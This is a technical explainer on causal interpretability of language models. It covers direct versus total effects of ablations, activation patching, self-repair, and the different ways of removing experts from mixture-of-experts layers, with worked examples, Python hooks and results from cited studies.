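A hook replaces one value, and the model computes the rest of the run as usual. If a router, gate or halting test depends on that value, the ablated run may use different components from the intact run. The measured effect then includes both the loss of the component's output and the effects of the new path.

### Separating the two effects

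Suppose a component outputs 2, and a gate adds 5 to that value if it is positive and subtracts 5 otherwise. The model outputs 7. If an experimenter zeroes the component, the gate subtracts 5 and the model outputs −5. The output drops by 12, although the component itself supplied only 2.

Let Y(*c*, *p*) be the output when the component's value is *c* and the run follows path *p*. If the ablation changes *c* to *c*′ and the model responds by changing *p* to *p*′, then

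total effect = Y(*c*, *p*) − Y(*c*′, *p*′)

direct effect = Y(*c*, *p*) − Y(*c*′, *p*)

effect through the path = Y(*c*, *p*) − Y(*c*, *p*′).

Statisticians call the path a mediator, because part of the component's effect passes through it.

| Component's value | Gate | Output | Drop from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +5 | 7 | – |
| 0 | −5 | −5 | 12, the total effect |
| 0 | +5 | 5 | 2, the direct effect |
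| 2 | −5 | −3 | 10, the effect through the path |

The model never produces the last two rows by itself, so the experimenter has to force the gate.

### When the parts do not add up

Now suppose the gate multiplies the value by 3 if it is positive and by 1 otherwise. The intact output is 6, and zeroing the component reduces it to 0, a total effect of 6. If the gate is held at 3, zeroing the component still reduces the output to 0, so the direct effect is also 6. If the component is left at 2 and the gate is forced to 1, the output is 2, so the effect through the path is 4.

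The two parts add up to 10, which is 4 more than the total. Four units of the output need both the component and the higher multiplier, so each measurement counts them. The correction of −4 is called the interaction:

interaction = total effect − direct effect − effect through the path.

The experimenter can avoid this double counting by making the changes one after the other, but the split then depends on the order. Removing the component first assigns 6 to the component and 0 to the path. Changing the path first assigns 4 to the path and 2 to the component.

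The same problem affects activation patching. A researcher can put a value from an altered prompt into a normal run, or put the normal value into a run on the altered prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two results differ by the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. The interaction is zero if the two changes add, as in the first example. For smooth functions, it is at most the product of the size of the component's change, the size of the bypass's change and the maximum curvature of the function that follows. This bound does not cover a gate that switches abruptly.

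How closely the two kinds of patching agree therefore depends on the choice of prompts. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, both kinds ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.509 on the sentences about Mary and John, with unrelated names in the altered prompt, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

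Components that a researcher ablates together can also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small reduced its preference for the right name less than ablating only the 26 heads known to perform the task did.

### Replaying recorded decisions

To measure a direct effect, the experimenter records the decisions of the intact model, then ablates the component and overwrites each new decision with the recorded one. In the toy model, the decisions depend on the outputs of `router` and `halt`. Both are modules, so hooks can do this:

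```python
gates = [model.blocks[1].router, model.blocks[2].halt]
saved = {gate: [] for gate in gates}

def record(module, args, output):
    saved[module].append(output.clone())

def replay(module, args, output):
    return saved[module].pop(0)      # use the recorded values in order

def skip(module, args, output):
    return args[0]                   # pass the block's input on unchanged

def run(x, hooks):
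    handles = [m.register_forward_hook(f) for m, f in hooks]
    y = model(x)
    for h in handles:
        h.remove()
    return y

first = model.blocks[0]
intact = run(x, [(g, record) for g in gates])
free = run(x, [(first, skip)])
fixed = run(x, [(first, skip)] + [(g, replay) for g in gates])
```

The code ablates the first plain block. The difference between `intact` and `free` gives the total effect, and the difference between `intact` and `fixed` gives the direct effect. The halting layer runs once per pass, so replaying its outputs in order also reproduces the number of passes. Recording the decisions in the ablated run and replaying them in the intact model would measure the effect through the path.

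The experimenter also has to define what counts as the path. The router's scores select an expert and also scale its output, and the code above fixes both. To fix the selection but let the scaling change, the experimenter would have to intercept the call to `argmax`, which a module hook can't reach.

### Frozen attention patterns

Researchers at Anthropic apply the same idea to attention. For each token, an attention head gives every available token a weight, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, which form the head's attention pattern. Every head runs on every token, but the pattern determines where the head's information comes from.

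*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs, which show how a language model gets from one prompt to its next token. To build them, it replaces the model's MLPs with features, units that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and freezes every attention pattern at the values recorded for that prompt.

Freezing makes the effect of one feature on another linear. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens that carry the values 4 and 8, so it outputs 5. With frozen weights, raising the first value by 1 always adds 0.75. Without freezing, the change could also alter the weights. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the number by which each normalization layer divides. The input to a feature *t* is then a sum over earlier sources *s*,

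input to *t* = Σ *aₛ wₛₜ*,

where *aₛ* is the source's activation and *wₛₜ* is a constant for that prompt. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for the features' errors, so the frozen version gives exactly the same output as the model on the original prompt. The two could still respond differently to an ablation. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features to check, the results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

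Freezing attention patterns leaves out why a head attends to one token and not another. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. In the Sally example, the relevant heads gave high scores to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from those scores, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The method explains individual scores, but it doesn't automatically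 show how tokens compete for a head's attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the causes of attention from a single run, without replacing the MLPs.

### Would the altered model ever take the frozen path?

One objection to freezing is that it can create a state the model would never reach. In the first example, the gate adds 5 only when the component's value is positive, so an ordinary run never adds 5 when the value is 0. This mismatch is a form of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Later layers may fail because the values they receive are inconsistent, and the direct effect would include that failure.

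The total effect shows what the model does when it runs without the component, which is what an engineer who wants to delete the component needs to know. The direct effect estimates what the component contributed along the path that the intact model took.

Letting the path change doesn't guarantee a realistic state either. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) points out that any ablation can produce activations that no input would. The objection to freezing the path is strongest when the ablation would have changed many decisions, because freezing then sends unusual values through many components. The experimenter can count those changes by also recording the decisions in the `free` run.

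### Self-repair on a fixed path

An ablation can have a small effect even when the component contributed a lot, because later components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The researchers measured how much each layer contributed to the score of the model's top answer, with the outputs of all other layers held fixed. They also measured how far that score fell when they ablated the layer.

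They expected the fall to be at least as large as the contribution, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the contribution. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's score, also compensated by reducing it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The relationship between the ablated layer's contribution and the later layers' response was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected of causing such behaviour.

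Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

Some of the repair needs no response from any later head or MLP. The final normalization layer divides the activations by their overall size, *S*. Removing a head often reduces that size to *S*′, which magnifies everything that remains. If the original score is *ℓ* and the head contributed *d*, the score changes by about

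(*S*/*S*′ − 1)*ℓ* − (*S*/*S*′)*d*.

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization alone makes up for more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization made up for roughly 30% of a head's contribution, on average, on the tokens where the head contributed most. They suggest freezing normalization during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the size most.

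Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested whether compensation maintains a behaviour. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying the right name in the sentences about Mary and John. Removing all three reduced the model's margin in favour of that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run reduced the margin by a further 0.57.

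Backup heads are hard to find because ablating one in an intact model has little effect. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much each head's effect grows after they remove the main heads. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Replaying the original normalization raised the score of Gong and colleagues' method to 0.983, so normalization does not explain the backups.

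Compensation may also be part of normal processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families partly reverse the output of the layer just before them, even without an ablation. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added part of it back, especially early in the network. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern in intact runs but still compensates for ablations, so the pattern can't fully explain compensation.

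### Separating compensation from a change of path

Every layer of GPT-2 runs on every token, with or without an ablation, so its backup heads compensate for ablated heads without changing the path. Replaying routing decisions would not stop this compensation. In a model with conditional computation, an ablation can trigger compensation and change the path at the same time.

An experimenter can separate them with three ablated runs, each holding less fixed than the one before. Suppose the first example also has a later layer that makes up half of any shortfall from the component's usual 2:

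| Held at its recorded value | Output after ablation | Drop from 7 | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later layer and the gate | 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 | 2 | 2, the component's own contribution |
| The gate only | 0 + 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 | −1, compensation on the fixed path |
| Nothing | 0 + 1 − 5 = −4 | 11 | 10, the change of path |

The second row gives the direct effect with the path held fixed. McGrath and colleagues use "direct effect" for the first row, so readers comparing papers need to check what the researchers held fixed.

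Attention patterns are an intermediate case, because the same heads run but may attend to different tokens. In the Sally example, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the heads to change the model's answer. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they had to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that the other heads had been compensating by changing where they attended.

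### Conditional collapse

A network can also learn to apply a condition through its arithmetic alone, without a router or `if` statement. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) examines what happens when an ablation removes such a condition.

Khemais trained small transformers on a lookup task. Each input lists three key-value pairs, followed by a marker and one more token. Under marker A, that token is the key to look up. Under marker B, it is a scrambled version of the key, which the network has to unscramble first. The condition has collapsed if the ablated network treats both formats the same way.

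The theory relies on three main assumptions:

- The components add their outputs to a running total, each along fixed directions.
- Removing some components leaves the outputs of the others unchanged.
- A linear function turns the total into a score, and the network reads the input as format A if the score is positive and as format B if it is negative.

Two inputs with the same right answer, one in each format, might have scores of 4 and −2. If the ablated components contributed 3 to the first score and −3 to the second, both scores become 1. The network then treats both inputs as format A and makes a predictable mistake on the second. Khemais proves that both scores move to their midpoint exactly when the removed contributions are equal and opposite and nothing left in the network distinguishes the two inputs.

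The same assumptions explain why patching and weight ablation can disagree. Suppose two components share the work:

| Input and intervention | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Format B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Format B, with component 1 patched from the format A run | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Format B, with component 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |

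Patching component 1 changes the score by 1.5, the difference between the component's contributions to the score on the two inputs. Ablating it removes only its contribution on the current input, −0.5, so the component looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. This resembles self-repair, but component 2 has not changed.

Khemais proves that removing a component's contribution by editing its weights has the same effect as removing it from the activations during a run, if the experimenter ablates only that component. The disagreement therefore does not come from editing weights instead of activations.

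The second assumption often fails in a real transformer, because an MLP reads the output of the attention heads in its own layer. Let *r* be the MLP's usual input, η the contribution removed from a head, and *g* the calculation done by the MLP and its normalization. Ablating the head changes the MLP's output by

*g*(*r* − η) − *g*(*r*),

which the simple theory treats as zero. Khemais calls this an interaction too. It disappears if the experimenter ablates only the MLP.

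The tests on trained networks gave mixed support for the theory. Ablating a single head made one network wrongly unscramble the key on 93% of the format A inputs, while it still answered 96% of the format B inputs correctly. Ablating the MLP in the same layer as well reversed the error. The network then took the token at face value on 97.7% of the format B inputs and answered nearly all the format A inputs correctly. The theory rules out such a reversal if both ablations meet its conditions. Measurements showed that the larger ablation did not meet them, because the contributions it removed were far from equal and opposite.

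In another network, patching one MLP's output changed the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the weights that produce that output left 57% of the answers correct. The theory predicts this kind of disagreement.

Exact equality never occurs in practice, so Khemais also derived a version of the theorem with tolerances. Across 39 ablations, this version guaranteed a collapse for 10% of the input pairs tested, although 44.5% collapsed. The size of the interaction was more informative. The larger the interaction, the less often the theory predicted the ablated network's answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

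The first 14 ablations had suggested a threshold above which the theory failed, but 9 of the full 39 violated it. Khemais then relaxed the rule for choosing components and found a correlation of −0.90 over 15 ablations on a second lookup task, using a single smaller network. An experimenter can therefore use the interaction to rank ablations by how well the additive theory is likely to fit, but there is no tested cutoff for rejecting the theory.

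## What happens when one expert is removed from a mixture-of-experts layer?

The earlier hook on the toy model zeroed expert 2 without changing the router's choice. Other ways of removing an expert send its tokens to a different expert, or change how much weight the remaining experts' outputs get. Published experiments use several of these methods, and different methods can give results on the same model that differ by a factor of thousands.

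### From router scores to the layer's output

A typical mixture-of-experts layer processes a token *x* in four steps:

1. The router gives each expert *i* a score *sᵢ*.
2. The layer selects the set *T* of the *k* experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns their scores into weights that add up to 1: *gᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*), where the sum runs over the experts *j* in *T*.
4. The selected experts process the token, and the layer outputs the weighted sum *y* = Σ *gᵢEᵢ*(*x*).

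The block then adds *y* to the data passing through it.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs the two with the highest scores for each token. For one token, experts 1 to 4 have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the first three would output 4, 1 and 2. The layer runs only experts 1 and 2, gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and outputs 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 1 = 3.19.

### Four operations called removal

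An experimenter who wants to remove expert 1 has at least four options.

| Operation | Weight on expert 1 | Weight on expert 2 | Weight on expert 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 | – | 3.19 |
| Zero its output | 0.73, times 0 | 0.27 | – | 0.27 |
| Mask its score before selection | – | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.38 |
| Drop it and renormalize | – | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| Substitute its mean output, here 3 | 0.73, times 3 | 0.27 | – | 2.46 |

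The drop in output ranges from 0.73 to 2.92, although the expert, the token and the router's scores are the same in every row.

Zeroing removes expert 1's contribution and changes nothing else in the layer. Masking sets expert 1's score to minus infinity before step 2, so expert 3 takes its place. The layer then behaves as if it had never contained expert 1, which suits an engineer who wants to delete the expert to save memory. Masking also changes the path, so the result includes the output of expert 3, which the intact run did not use.

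Renormalizing leaves expert 1's place empty but raises expert 2's weight from 0.27 to 1. It requires at least one selected expert to remain, so it can't work in the toy model, which selects only one. Substituting expert 1's mean output keeps the selection and the weights, and removes only the information in expert 1's output that was specific to this token.

The masked output is the sum of expert 2's original contribution (0.27), the increase from its higher weight (0.35), and expert 3's contribution (0.76). Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, similarly split the error from masking into a substitution error, which comes from exchanging one expert's contribution for another's, and a renormalization error, which comes from rescaling the surviving experts. They argue that the substitution error dominates, because rescaling changes only the size of the surviving outputs,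 not their direction. Their argument assumes that the model's routing weights add up to 1 during training, which is not true of every model.

### The same experts, disabled in different ways

Some models skip the normalization in step 3. They compute a probability for every expert in the layer and use the selected experts' raw probabilities as weights. In the example, the probabilities of experts 1 and 2 are 0.58 and 0.21, so the weights add up to 0.79. If an experimenter drops expert 1 from such a model and renormalizes, the total weight becomes 1, a value that never occurred in training.

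Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, measured how much this matters. They disabled half of the experts in each layer of five trained models, choosing those with the lowest activation on a sample of web text. They disabled the same experts in four ways, three of which are in the table above. The fourth masks the experts during selection but weights the replacements by their original raw probabilities, which would give 0.21 × 1 + 0.13 × 2 = 0.47 in the example.

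The results are perplexities on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Weights in training | Intact | Zeroed | Masked, training rule | Dropped and renormalized | Masked, raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Raw | 10.89 | 798.58 | 232.77 | 16,072.70 | 352.42 |
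| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Raw | 9.00 | 17.21 | 45.20 | 258,621.64 | 16.64 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | Normalized | 7.89 | 112.63 | 44.26 | 73.98 | 10,301.60 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | Normalized | 9.22 | 256.08 | 73.28 | 186.57 | 4,095.87 |
| Qwen3-30B | Normalized | 8.01 | 11.23 | 10.90 | 11.54 | 111.84 |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, zeroing and renormalizing keep the same surviving experts, so the 15,027-fold difference between their results comes entirely from the weights. In every model, the worst operation breaks the weighting rule used in training. A model fails when the experimenter adds normalization after training on raw probabilities, or removes normalization that was used in training. Cheng and colleagues had predicted this from the total weight in each case.

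Zeroing does more damage than masking in OLMoE and both Granite models, but less in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. An experimenter therefore can't assume that either operation always does less damage.

Which experts are removed also matters. When Cheng and colleagues zeroed half of the experts in Granite-3.1-3B, perplexity was 112.63 if they chose the least active experts and between 11,428 and 93,759 if they chose at random.

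The metric can also hide the difference between operations. With half of OLMoE's experts disabled, accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam, was 24.0% after zeroing, 24.5% after masking and 26.4% after renormalizing. All three are close to the 25% expected from guessing, even though the perplexities range from 233 to 16,073. With a quarter of the experts disabled, accuracy still differed between zeroing and masking. The model answered 360 questions correctly after zeroing but not after masking, and 215 correctly after masking but not after zeroing.

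Renormalizing the router weights also affects the result when changing *k*, the number of experts selected for each token. OLMoE normally selects eight. When Cheng and colleagues reduced this to two, perplexity rose to 55.66 with the raw probabilities and to 105,420 with renormalized weights.

### Which tokens should the mean cover?

An expert runs on only some of the tokens in a reference set, so an experimenter computing its mean output has to specify how to treat the others.

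Suppose a reference set has ten tokens, and the router sends two of them to expert 1, which outputs 4 and 2. The mean over those two tokens is 3, the value in the table. If the experimenter averages over all ten tokens and counts the other eight as zero, the mean is 0.6 and the ablated layer outputs 0.71 instead of 2.46. This is close to zeroing the expert's output, though the experimenter would still call it mean ablation.

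A third possibility is to average the expert's outputs over all ten tokens, including the eight the router sent elsewhere. According to Lasby and colleagues, HC-SMoE, a method for merging similar experts, represents each expert by such an average. But expert 1 was never trained to give sensible outputs for those eight tokens, so including them could shift the mean almost anywhere.

The best replacement for a removed expert's output is usually its mean over the tokens routed to that expert. The layer uses the replacement only when the router selects the expert, so it should be typical of the expert's output for those tokens. *MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaces whole experts with this mean to save memory, and keeps the weight that the router assigns to each token.

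Instead of keeping the weight, the experimenter could replace the product of weight and output with its average. This would also remove the information in the weight, which shows how highly the router scored the expert for the current token.

Zhang and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts in five models, using 100 text samples to compute the means, and measured average accuracy on nine tasks.

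| Model | Intact (%) | A quarter of experts replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.63 | 61.04 |
| Moonlight | 71.56 | 69.10 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.16 | 66.12 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 71.89 | 71.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.76 | 72.69 |

Zhang and colleagues picked experts with low router weights and outputs that varied little, the ones a constant can replace most easily. These small losses therefore don't show that a typical expert's output is close to constant.

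### Packed experts

In the toy model, each expert is a module with its own name. The Transformers library no longer keeps them apart. Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* describes how the library packs the experts' weights into shared tensors when it loads a model. Mixtral, for example, has eight experts per layer, each with three weight matrices. Two of them, `w1` and `w3`, expand the input, and `w2` turns the result into the expert's output:

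```
Saved file                            Loaded model
experts.0.w1.weight  to  experts.7    } experts.gate_up_proj
experts.0.w3.weight  to  experts.7    }
experts.0.w2.weight  to  experts.7      experts.down_proj
```

The library combines the 24 matrices in the file into two tensors, each indexed by expert number along its first dimension. The module tree has an entry for `experts` but none for expert 2, so the experimenter can't attach a hook to expert 2 alone. As with fused convolutions, the library reverses the change when it saves the model, so the file still lists each expert separately.

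The order of the remaining dimensions varies. According to VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, the files for one Qwen model store the two dimensions of each expert's matrix in the opposite order from the loaded model. This doesn't matter for ablating a whole expert, because `down_proj[2]` selects expert 2 in either order, but an experimenter who wants to ablate a single neuron inside an expert has to check which dimension holds the neurons.

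### The routine that runs the experts

The library also has several routines for computing the experts' outputs, which Hugging Face's *Experts backends* lists. The user can choose one when loading the model or change it later:

```python
model.set_experts_implementation("eager")
```

| Routine | How it works | Compiles as one graph |
|---|---|---|
| `eager` | Loops over the experts in use and runs each on its tokens | No |
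| `batched_mm` | Copies the selected experts' weights for each token, then multiplies everything in one batch | Yes |
| `grouped_mm` | Sorts the tokens by expert, then runs one grouped multiplication | Yes |

Other routines pass the work to external GPU kernels, such as `deepgemm` and `sonicmoe`. An NVIDIA library, like Hugging Face's, offers both a loop and a grouped routine. NVIDIA's library uses the loop by default.

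The looped version is the easiest to inspect, because each turn of the loop produces a tensor that belongs to one expert. But the program has to read the router's choices for the current tokens to determine which experts to loop over, and this data-dependent step causes a graph break when `torch.compile` captures the model. The batched and grouped routines treat the router's choices as data, so they can compile as one graph, but each expert's outputs are some of the rows in a larger tensor.

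A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token at a time. If the user selects `grouped_mm` on a GPU, Transformers automatically switches to `batched_mm` for the second stage because `batched_mm` is much faster for small numbers of tokens. On a CPU, Transformers keeps `grouped_mm` for both stages.

Suppose an experimenter ablates expert 2 by editing the grouped routine. On a GPU, the ablation would work on the prompt but stop without an error at the first generated token, when the model switches to a different routine. A test that only scores existing text would miss this because it never generates tokens. Explicitly selecting `eager` or `batched_mm` avoids the switch. The experimenter should use the same routine for the intact run, since rounding differences between routines can occasionally change which experts the router selects.

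### Where an intervention can still go

It is safer to intervene outside the routine. The module that holds the packed experts receives the tokens, the numbers of the selected experts and their weights. If a model passes them in that order, this hook zeroes expert 2's contribution:

```python
def zero_expert_2(module, args):
    x, chosen, weights = args
    return x, chosen, weights.masked_fill(chosen == 2, 0.0)

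handle = layer.mlp.experts.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_expert_2)
```

Giving an expert a weight of zero has the same effect as setting its output to zero. The hook runs before the library calls any of the routines, so the ablation doesn't depend on which routine the library calls.

The other three operations need small changes:

- To drop the expert and renormalize, the hook also divides the remaining weights by their sum.
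- To mask the expert, the experimenter has to change its score before the selection. If the router module makes the selection itself, a hook on its output has to redo that step with the masked scores.
- To substitute the mean, the hook sets the weight to zero, and a second hook adds the original weight times the mean to the module's output.

Computing expert 2's mean output requires its output for every token that selected it, but the faster routines never return one expert's output separately. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum, the experimenter can get exactly these outputs by calling the module again with a weight of 1 on expert 2 and 0 on all the others.

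Setting `down_proj[2]` to zero also works if the expert adds no constant, but the change lasts until the experimenter restores the weights.

### Three experts out of 6,144

Most experts can be removed one at a time with little effect on average performance, but Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a few whose removal is disastrous. They zeroed an expert by skipping it whenever the router selected it and letting no other expert take its place.

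Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each. Su and colleagues identified three "super experts" among these 6,144, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Skipping them raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86. Skipping three random experts instead gave 8.71, or 8.70 when they came from the same layers as the super experts.

The models lost different abilities to different degrees:

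| Model and test | Super experts | Intact (%) | Super experts skipped (%) | Random experts skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average of nine tasks | 3 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, school mathematics | 3 | 89.61 | 42.38 | 89.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning, harder mathematics | 3 | 88.00 | 1.40 | 89.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder mathematics | 10 | 97.60 | 4.00 | 98.00 |
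| Mixtral-8x7B, average of nine tasks | 1 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 |

On the harder mathematics problems, Qwen3 without its super experts repeated itself in nearly every answer until it reached the length limit. Perplexity was a poor measure of this kind of failure. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, even though it lost almost all its ability to solve the problems.

Cheng and colleagues also zeroed experts in Qwen3-30B and measured perplexity on the same text collection. Disabling the least active half, 3,072 experts, multiplied perplexity by 1.4, compared with 6.9 for skipping the three super experts. Perplexity was 11.23 without rescaling the surviving weights and 11.54 with rescaling, a difference too small to affect this comparison. Their selection method probably kept the super experts, because those have exceptionally high activations.

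Those activations explain why removing the super experts damages the model. On the first token of a text, the router gives these experts very high scores, and they add values far larger than normal to the running total. Later attention heads then direct much of their attention to that token, a pattern called an attention sink. To identify super experts, Su and colleagues searched the layers where the extreme values form for experts whose largest output was above that of 99.5% of all experts and at least a tenth of the model's maximum. In Qwen3, the three super experts had largest outputs of 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reached 63.5.

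After the removal, attention to the first token fell by about 90% across layers. The measured effect is therefore a total effect that includes changes to attention throughout the network, and it does not show that three experts do the model's mathematics.

Mean ablation would also work poorly for super experts. Their outputs are extreme on the first token and ordinary on others, so a mean over all their routed tokens could be too small for the first token and too large for the rest. A separate mean for first tokens would represent their outputs more faithfully.

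The set of super experts was the same before and after the models' later training, and it varied very little across web text, mathematics and code. This makes them easier to study than most experts, whose importance depends heavily on the input.

### Pruning half of the experts

Engineers remove experts to save memory, and their results provide much of the evidence about how many a model needs. Lasby and colleagues use the masking operation, in which the router selects from the experts that remain. Their method, REAP, removes the experts with the lowest value of

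*Sᵢ* = average of *gᵢ*(*x*) · ‖*Eᵢ*(*x*)‖ over the tokens routed to expert *i*,

where ‖*Eᵢ*(*x*)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. As with mean ablation, the choice of tokens matters. Suppose one expert runs on 1% of tokens and contributes 10 each time, and another runs on half of them and contributes 0.5. Averaged over all tokens, they score 0.1 and 0.25, so the rare specialist would go first. Averaged over their own tokens, they score 10 and 0.5, and REAP keeps the specialist.

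Lasby and colleagues compared REAP with removing the experts that the router selects least often. With half of the experts gone and no further training, the average scores on code generation were:

| Model | Intact | REAP | Least-used experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.558 | 0.541 | 0.452 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.580 | 0.515 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.636 | 0.619 | 0.010 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.631 | 0.624 | 0.056 |

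Within each row, all the pruned models lost the same number of experts by the same operation. In Qwen3-Coder-480B, which experts were removed determined whether the model stayed nearly intact or could barely write a working program. A low selection count is not good evidence that a model can do without an expert.

In the REAP results, half of a model's experts were redundant only for the kind of text used to choose which ones to remove. Lasby and colleagues had chosen them using examples of code, and the same pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 0.721 to 0.503 on multiple-choice questions. When they used general web text instead, code generation collapsed, and several of the pruned models scored zero on it.

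Cheng and colleagues' masked run on Qwen3-30B used the same operation and also removed half of the experts. Perplexity rose from 8.01 to 10.90, which fits the moderate losses under REAP, although the run used a different criterion to choose the experts. The MoNE results are not comparable with either, because replacing an expert with its mean output keeps part of that expert's contribution.

### Finding out what an expert does

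Removing an expert measures how much the model depends on it, but doesn't show which inputs the expert handles or why the router chose it. Two 2026 studies tried to describe experts in words without removing any.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that an expert may do little even when the router selects it, since its output may be close to zero. They looked for the text where each expert's weighted output was largest, using the same product of weight and output length as REAP. A language model read the top 20 passages for each expert and wrote a one-sentence label, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. A second language model used the label to decide which new passages activated the expert.

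Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology.

One test of whether the experts affect the output used 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, written so that the expert should promote a particular word. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should respond at the second "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on sentences written for other experts.

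Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they calculated each contribution from a run with no expert removed. The calculation leaves out how later layers would respond if the expert were missing, so its results can't be compared with the removal effects that Su and colleagues or others report. Herbst and colleagues recommend ablations as a further check on the labels.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, instead studied why the router selects an expert. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each expert, they estimated how ablating each feature would change the router's decision, and kept the 45 features with the greatest effect. A language model compared passages where one of these features was active and the router chose the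 expert with passages where the feature was active but the router did not choose it. The language model then described when the router selects the expert.

This method ablates the features and measures the change in the router's decision. It could help an experimenter predict which inputs an expert's removal will affect, but it doesn't measure the effect of the removal.

RouterInterp's descriptions got an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues also ran Herbst and colleagues' method, which got 0.38 and 0.31 in the same test. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, because the tests differ. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so a program that always answers "yes" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, where the same program would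 score 0.26. They also applied a stricter standard for a match.

The two studies also disagree about specialization. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features of each expert and grouped all features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its features would fall into one cluster. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for randomly chosen features. One expert responded both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

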